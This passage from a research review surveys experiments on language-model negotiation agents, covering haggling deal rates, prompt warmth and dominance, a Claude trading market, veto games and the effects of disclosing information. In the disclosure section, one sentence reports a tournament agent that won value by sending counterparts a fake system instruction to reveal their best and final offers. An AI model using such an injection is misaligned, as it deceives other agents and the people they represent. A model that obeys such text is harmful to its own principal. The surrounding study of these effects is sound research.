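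The three-model example shows why this can lead to different advice from a leaderboard. With equal splits and failures counted as zero, a company that uses A earns 45 on average whichever model its counterpart uses. A company that uses B earns 45 against A or B but only 25 against C. The leaderboard ranks the models equally, but A does as well as B against A or B and better against C, so a company that does not know its counterpart's model should choose A.

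A meta-game keeps a separate payoff for each pairing of models, so it can include losses from mismatch, but it does not explain them. A low payoff might come from a failed negotiation, a late deal, a poor use of the items or an unfavourable split. Companies may also settle on a pair of models that wastes value, because an equilibrium requires only that neither company can do better by switching models alone.

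### Haggling over consumer goods

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine older models on price haggling. Five came from OpenAI, two from DeepSeek and two from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. Each model bought from and sold to every model, including a copy of itself. The products were cars, electronics and properties with real retail prices. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated.

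Each pairing negotiated over 50 products with five different budgets, making 20,250 negotiations across all pairings. The budgets were 120% of the retail price, the retail price, the midpoint between retail and wholesale, the wholesale cost, and 80% of the wholesale cost. Negotiations could last up to 30 rounds, and GPT-4o judged whether the buyer had accepted.

At the lowest budget, the agents should not agree, because any price within the buyer's budget is below the seller's cost. A seller that never loses money can therefore close at most 80% of its negotiations, or 60% if it insists on a profit. GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B, the smaller Qwen model, had above-average deal rates at every budget, including the lowest.

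Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-3.5 made harmful deals most often. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget 11.8% of the time as a buyer and sold below cost 7.9% of the time as a seller. The corresponding rates were 6.3% and 5.8% for GPT-3.5, and 1.7% and 0.5% for DeepSeek-R1. At the lowest budget, Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost almost 18.5% of the time.

Some buyers also paid more than the retail price when their budget allowed it. This often happened after the seller asked for the budget and the buyer revealed it, despite instructions not to unless necessary. DeepSeek's models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did not overpay in this way.

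Other negotiations ran to the 30-round limit because the buyer kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum. Zhu, Sun and colleagues call this a deadlock, and it was especially common among weaker buyers with low budgets. Surplus is lost in a deadlock only when the buyer's budget is above the seller's cost.

Some models that negotiated good prices closed relatively few deals. OpenAI's o3 obtained the largest discounts as a buyer and held its price exceptionally well as a seller, but its deal rate as a seller was below average at every budget. GPT-4o-mini earned the highest profit per sale but also closed few deals. GPT-4.1 combined good prices with enough sales to earn the highest total profit.

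The choice of seller model affected prices more than the choice of buyer model did. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, changing the buyer model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, changing the seller model moved it by up to 14.9 points.

To estimate what a weaker agent costs its owner, the researchers compared 39 cases in which all seven selected pairings had reached a deal. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed on an average discount of 6.1%. When R1 bought from GPT-3.5, the average discount was 17.4%, and the average payment was 14.1% lower than between the two R1s. That 14.1% is lost revenue, although the researchers describe it as the seller earning less. The seller's profit fell by a larger percentage because its costs stayed the same. When GPT-3.5 bought from R1, it paid about 2% more than R1 did as a buyer from the same seller.

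These comparisons all pair DeepSeek's model with a weaker model from another developer, so they don't separate the effect of a model's strength from the effect of its developer. They also leave out failed negotiations. The paper gives prices for each pair but deal rates only for each seller, averaged over buyers.

The underlying design is better suited than PieArena's to measuring a mismatch penalty, because matched and mixed pairs negotiate over the same products with the same budgets. Each ordered pair has 150 negotiations in which the budget allows the seller a profit. At an agreement rate of about 90%, the penalty for two models would have a standard error of roughly 2.4 percentage points. The researchers have released their data, so others could calculate the penalty.

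Bargaining strength can also differ greatly within one model family. In a further experiment, six Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), negotiated with each other as buyers and sellers. The larger models generally got better prices in both roles, as they did against DeepSeek-R1.

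## Disagreement when one developer's models fill every seat

When a GPT model and a Qwen model fail to agree, the difference between their developers is one possible explanation. Experiments in which one developer supplies every agent can test it. If copies of one model miss good deals because of their instructions, their information or the rules, those causes alone could explain a mixed pair's failure, even if differences in training played no part. These experiments can't show that mixing developers is harmless, because a mixed pair might have the same problems and some of its own.

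### Warm and ruthless instructions

In February 2025, MIT held an online tournament for negotiating agents. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues asked entrants from more than 40 countries to write prompts, then ran 180,098 negotiations between the resulting agents (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025; published in PNAS in 2026). Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so the agents differed only in their prompts.

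In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. Each agent met every other agent in its round twice in each of these four scenarios. These meetings total exactly 180,098, so no agent faced a counterpart with its own prompt.

The researchers had GPT-4.5 score each prompt from 0 to 100 on two traits. Warmth meant being friendly and showing empathy for the other side's needs, and dominance meant being forceful and pressing one's own interests. A prompt could score high on both. They then estimated how each trait related to an agent's results:

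outcome = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + error

Agents with warmer prompts reached deals significantly more often in both price and multi-issue negotiations. When impasses were counted, they also claimed more value for themselves and created more joint value. But among completed deals in the multi-issue cases, Vaccaro and colleagues found that warmer agents earned fewer points than colder ones and created no more joint value, so their advantage in those cases came from avoiding impasse.

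Dominant agents claimed more value in price negotiations, whether or not the average included failed negotiations. The researchers also describe dominant agents as more prone to impasse, but they report no significant effects of dominance on outcomes other than value claiming. The evidence that dominance causes impasse therefore looks weaker than the evidence that warmth prevents it.

Even when extra impasses cancel out the gains from dominance, the agent's owner may have no reason to change the prompt. For example, if each deal is worth 100, a dominant agent that closes 80% of its negotiations and keeps 60 per deal averages 48 per negotiation, the same as a warm agent that closes 96% and keeps 50. But the dominant agent's counterparts average only 32 per negotiation, compared with 48 for the warm agent's.

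A press release from MIT Sloan (2026) describes one entry, an agent called "The Art of the Deal", that was instructed to use "ruthless tactics" and told that fairness did not matter. Its counterparts routinely walked away, and it reached so few deals that it struggled to claim value. The release doesn't give its impasse rate. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", was instructed to build rapport and then use whatever it learned to extract as much value as possible. It did well at reaching deals, claiming value and creating it.

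In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh reports a caveat from Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, that ruthlessness may do less harm when the other side has no other option. In the tournament's price negotiations, each agent knew what it could get elsewhere, for example from a used furniture store. Liang and Xu's agents had no outside option, so a ruthless prompt might have caused fewer impasses among them.

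The entrants chose their own prompts, so warm prompts may have been better in other ways. The equation also includes only an agent's own traits, so, like PieArena's ranking, it cannot show whether two dominant agents clash or whether a dominant agent and a warm one work well together. GPT-4o-mini may be unusually prone to impasse, since it accounted for nearly all the failures to agree between copies of the same model in Liang and Xu's study. A stronger model might react less to the same prompts.

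### Two Claude models in a market for real goods

Instructions seemed to matter less in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a market in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack without consulting anyone.

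Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The employees exchanged goods based on only one of the all-Opus versions, in which the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Mixing strong and weak models did not obviously reduce the number of deals. The four versions produced 782 deals in total, and the three simulated ones averaged 199, slightly more than the real one. If the second all-Opus version produced as many deals as the first, the two mixed versions averaged about 205.

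Within the mixed versions, the same person completed about two more deals when represented by Opus than when represented by Haiku. Opus agents may have won some of these deals at the expense of Haiku agents, since only one buyer can get each item. An item was also 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell if Opus was selling it, but the evidence for this difference was weaker (p = 0.057). These figures don't measure impasse, because most of the 500 or more items in the real market went unsold and many of them may have attracted no interested buyer.

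The choice of model also affected prices. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, when the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. These differences shift surplus between buyer and seller without reducing the total. The owners barely noticed them. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06.

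Anthropic found no significant effect of telling an agent to bargain aggressively, but its estimates are too imprecise to support its conclusion that the choice of model mattered much more. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than other buyers (p = 0.778), which implies a standard error of about $2. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a saving of $3.30 to an overpayment of $4.50, a range that includes the $2.45 saved by using Opus. The estimated effect of aggressive instructions on the chance of a sale was 5.2 percentage points, with a standard error of more than 6. The study could easily have missed an effect as large as 10 points, so its result doesn't contradict the MIT tournament.

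Project Deal cannot test bargaining between models from different developers because every agent was a Claude model. Like the pairing of GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini, it compares a stronger model with a weaker one from the same developer. A market with Claude on one side and GPT on the other might have produced different prices, or failures that don't occur when the two Claude models trade with each other.

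### A compromise that never reached a vote

Agents in both the tournament and the market could reject a proposal and make another. In Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, a group gets only one final offer. Three copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B each represent a different group and try to get the best payoff for it. The game has three steps:

1. One representative publicly requests one of four plans.
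2. Another, the proposer, chooses the only plan that will go to a vote.
3. All three vote. If anyone votes no, each group receives a fallback payoff.

Here are the payoffs in one game.

| Plan | Proposer | Requesting party | Third party | Groups that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| P2 | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| P3 (fallback) | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| P4 | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |

The requesting party asked for P1, which would have benefited everyone. The proposer instead offered P2, which would have given its own group 77 points but left the requesting party with 33, nine fewer than the fallback. The requesting party voted no, and the proposer's group ended up with 41.

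The proposer could have worked out from the table that P2 would lose a vote if every representative followed its own interest. Offering P2 was therefore worth only 41 points to the proposer, compared with 51 for P1 and 57 for P4. The proposer's mistake was failing to anticipate the vote. Selfishness alone doesn't explain it, because a purely selfish proposer that thought one step ahead would have chosen P4.

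In all 60 games, the party at risk requested a plan that would benefit everyone, but such a plan passed in only 6. Ali also ran each game with a second copy of the proposer that was also shown the final column of the table. Both copies had every payoff and the same reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. With the extra column, such a plan passed in 31 games, an increase of 41.7 percentage points (95% interval 18.8 to 58.5).

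The veto did not prevent the groups from reaching a better plan. Voters could choose only between the offer and the fallback. Across both versions, all 37 offers that benefited everyone passed, including 16 of the compromises that favoured the proposer, so the requesting party never rejected a gain because the division was unfair. It voted against the other 83 offers, each of which would have left it with fewer points than the fallback.

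Without the veto, more plans would have passed, but they would have left somebody worse off. In an earlier set of games with GPT-4.1, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, and each of the 15 left a group worse off than the fallback. Two passed under unanimity, and both benefited everyone.

Whether the majority's plans count as waste depends on the measure. In the game above, P2 has the highest total, at 181 points compared with 169 for P1, 154 for P4 and 125 for the fallback, so efficiency alone would favour passing it. The same problem arose with the film deal in the first section that gave one firm a loss. If the groups could pay each other, P2 with compensation would be best for everyone, but the rules allowed no payments.

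The proposer may not have learned to think ahead from the extra column. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so choosing at random would have produced a good offer half the time. The proposer did far worse than that without the column and about as well as chance with it. Ali points out that a proposer could also succeed by picking any plan marked with a three.

Being copies of the same model did not help these agents predict each other. In a preliminary test, Qwen had voted in its own interest in all 12 cases where its vote decided the result, yet as proposer it often failed to predict that its copy would do the same. Ali did not test whether groups of different models do better or worse.

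### Exact information and the division of a price

Ali made every payoff public and varied only how the games were presented. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, changed what the agents knew. Their main experiments pair copies of the same model and cover ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

In the bargaining game, a seller with cost c and a buyer with value v take turns proposing a price. With "coarse information", each side knows its own figure and that a profitable price exists. With full information, each also knows the other's figure. The agents have two, four or six messages, and the last can only be an acceptance or a rejection.

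Any price p between c and v creates the same surplus, v − c. The researchers measure success with a score based on Nash's solution:

score = 4(v − p)(p − c)/(v − c)²

An equal split scores 1, a 90/10 split scores 0.36, and a failure to agree scores 0. A lower score can therefore mean either fewer deals or less equal ones. For the two models below, full information led to more deals on much less equal terms. (The overall score is the agreement rate times the score per deal.)

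| Model | Information | Agreement rate | Score per deal | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, four messages | Coarse | 70% | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.1, four messages | Full | 93% | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4.7, six messages | Coarse | 80% | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Grok 4.7, six messages | Full | 100% | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Efficiency averaged over all negotiations equals the agreement rate, as it does in PieArena's Service Quote case. Full information therefore raised efficiency by 23 points for GPT-5.1 and 20 points for Grok 4.7, even though both scores fell sharply.

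This is probably because an agent that knows its counterpart's limit can ask for almost all of the surplus without going past that limit. In two-message negotiations, one side makes a single offer and the other accepts or rejects it. GPT-5.1 sellers that made the offer kept 69% of the surplus in deals reached with coarse information and 97% with full information. The second figure is close to what the theory section predicts for a final offer between self-interested players. In the MIT tournament, one of the agents most successful at claiming value got similar information by sending its counterparts a fake system instruction to list their offers, including their best and final one.

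Having more messages did not always make GPT-5.1 less demanding. In the six-message games, the fifth message is the last chance to make an offer. Copies of GPT-5.1 made an offer at that point in 57% of negotiations with full information and 17% with coarse information. In those late offers, they asked for a larger share than in their own previous proposal 76.5% of the time with full information and 40% of the time with coarse information.

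Other models responded differently. With six messages, full information raised the overall score for seven of the ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, whose score rose from 0.71 to 0.83. Revealing a company's limit may therefore lead to a lopsided deal with some models but not others.

### Auctions in which good trades disappear

The same information had the opposite effect on agreement when agents named their prices simultaneously. In Erdogan and colleagues' auctions, three buyers each submit one bid and three sellers each submit one asking price, and nobody can revise a price. The rules match the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. Each pair trades at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. The auction stops at the first pair whose bid is below the asking price.

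Suppose a buyer values an item at $80 and a seller's cost is $40. If the buyer bids $70 and the seller asks for $50, they trade at $60. If each instead tries to keep $30 of the $40 surplus, the buyer bids $50, the seller asks for $70, and they don't trade. This is the Nash demand game with prices in place of tokens.

With coarse information, agents know how the buyers rank by value and how the sellers rank by cost. With full information, they know every exact value and cost. The change reduced the share of possible gains that the agents realized, but by very different amounts:

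| Model | Coarse information | Full information | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% | −7.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% | −19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% | −30.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% | −35.3 |

Full information led sellers to ask prices further above their costs in all ten models, and buyers to bid further below their values in nine. The agents lost trades mainly in markets with wide margins, where each side had the most room to claim a larger share. These losses did not come from matching the wrong buyers and sellers. For GPT-5.1, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the pairs formed by the submitted prices could have realized more than 99% of the possible gains if they had all traded.

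Ambitious demands did more damage when nobody could respond to them, as predicted in the theory section. Copies of Grok 4.7 always agreed in six-message bargaining with full information, but they lost more than a third of the possible gains in the auctions.

### How disclosure affects mixed pairs

Erdogan and colleagues also tested all six pairings of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.3, which come from four different developers. Full information reduced auction gains for every pair, by 4.9 to 14.6 points. Mixed pairs therefore had the same problem as copies. Comparing the size of the change shows whether disclosure also increased the mismatch penalty:

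change in penalty = average change in self-play − average change in cross-play

The comparison can also include a trading game in which two agents swap units of resources they value differently. With coarse information, each agent knows which resource the other prefers. With full information, it also knows the exact values. In one game with coarse information, two copies of Sonnet 5 swapped two units for two and reached the maximum total gain. With full information, one copy gave one unit and received two, which increased its own gain but reduced the total to 75% of the maximum.

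Here are the changes from coarse to full information for GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5, in percentage points of the maximum gain.

| Game | Copies of GPT-5.1 | Copies of Sonnet 5 | Self-play average | The two models together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | −8.8 | +13.5 | +2.4 | +2.4 |
| Auctions | −7.9 | −1.6 | −4.8 | Between −7.7 and −12.7 |

In the trading game, the mixed pair's change was almost exactly the average of the two self-play changes, so disclosure barely changed the mismatch penalty. In the auctions, disclosure increased the penalty by about 3 to 8 points. This is a range because the researchers report the mixed result separately for markets with narrow, medium and wide margins. These results fit the theory section's prediction that simultaneous demands expose a mismatch more than conversation does. But the evidence covers only one pair of models in 30 auction markets, so a difference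 of a few points could be due to chance.

The trading results also vary between models from the same developer. Full information reduced the gains between copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol from 97.7% to 90.8%, but raised those between copies of GPT-6 Luna from 68.9% to 79.0%.

A mediator can use exact information without showing it to either negotiator. In a smaller test with four models, the researchers had a third copy of the model propose a trade that each side could accept or reject. When given both sides' exact values, the mediator achieved close to the maximum total gain. Agents that negotiated directly in the same markets did better with coarse information.

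### Comparing these effects with the cost of mixing developers

Some of these changes had much larger effects than any difference between developers in the supply contracts. Every cross-family negotiation over those contracts ended in a deal, and the largest mismatch penalty was 3.3 points of efficiency.

| Change | Agents | Outcome measured | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show how many groups gain | Copies of Qwen3-Next-80B | Games that end with a gain for everyone | +42 |
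| Coarse to full information, bargaining | Copies of GPT-5.1, four messages | Agreement rate | +23 |
| Coarse to full information, auctions | Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 | Share of possible gains | −31 |
| Coarse to full information, auctions | Copies of Claude Sonnet 5 | Share of possible gains | −2 |
| Coarse to full information, trading | Copies of GPT-6 Sol | Share of possible gains | −7 |

The figures in this table measure different things. In bargaining over one price, an extra point of agreement is also an extra point of efficiency, but this is not true in Ali's games, because the plans have different totals and the one with the highest total may hurt a group. The MIT tournament's effects are on another scale, because they describe how outcomes vary with a prompt's score for warmth or dominance. Project Deal's price effects are in dollars and concern who gets the surplus.

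Some of the tasks also made failure likely. In each of Ali's final 60 games, another party had reason to reject the plan with the highest payoff for the proposer, but in the supply contracts, both sides had reason to accept any profitable deal. The flagship models from the supply contracts might show a much larger mismatch penalty than 3.3 points in Erdogan and colleagues' auctions.

Even on the same task, the two kinds of effect would bear on different questions. A change that hurts matched and mixed pairs equally leaves the mismatch penalty unchanged, as with private information in the theory section.

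Effects this large can still distort a cross-family experiment if conditions differ between the matched and mixed groups. Suppose a researcher tests two models that both behave like Qwen in Ali's games. If only the matched groups see how many parties gain from each plan, they will reach a mutually beneficial agreement about 52% of the time and the mixed groups about 10%. The researcher would find a 42-point mismatch penalty even though the two models behave identically.
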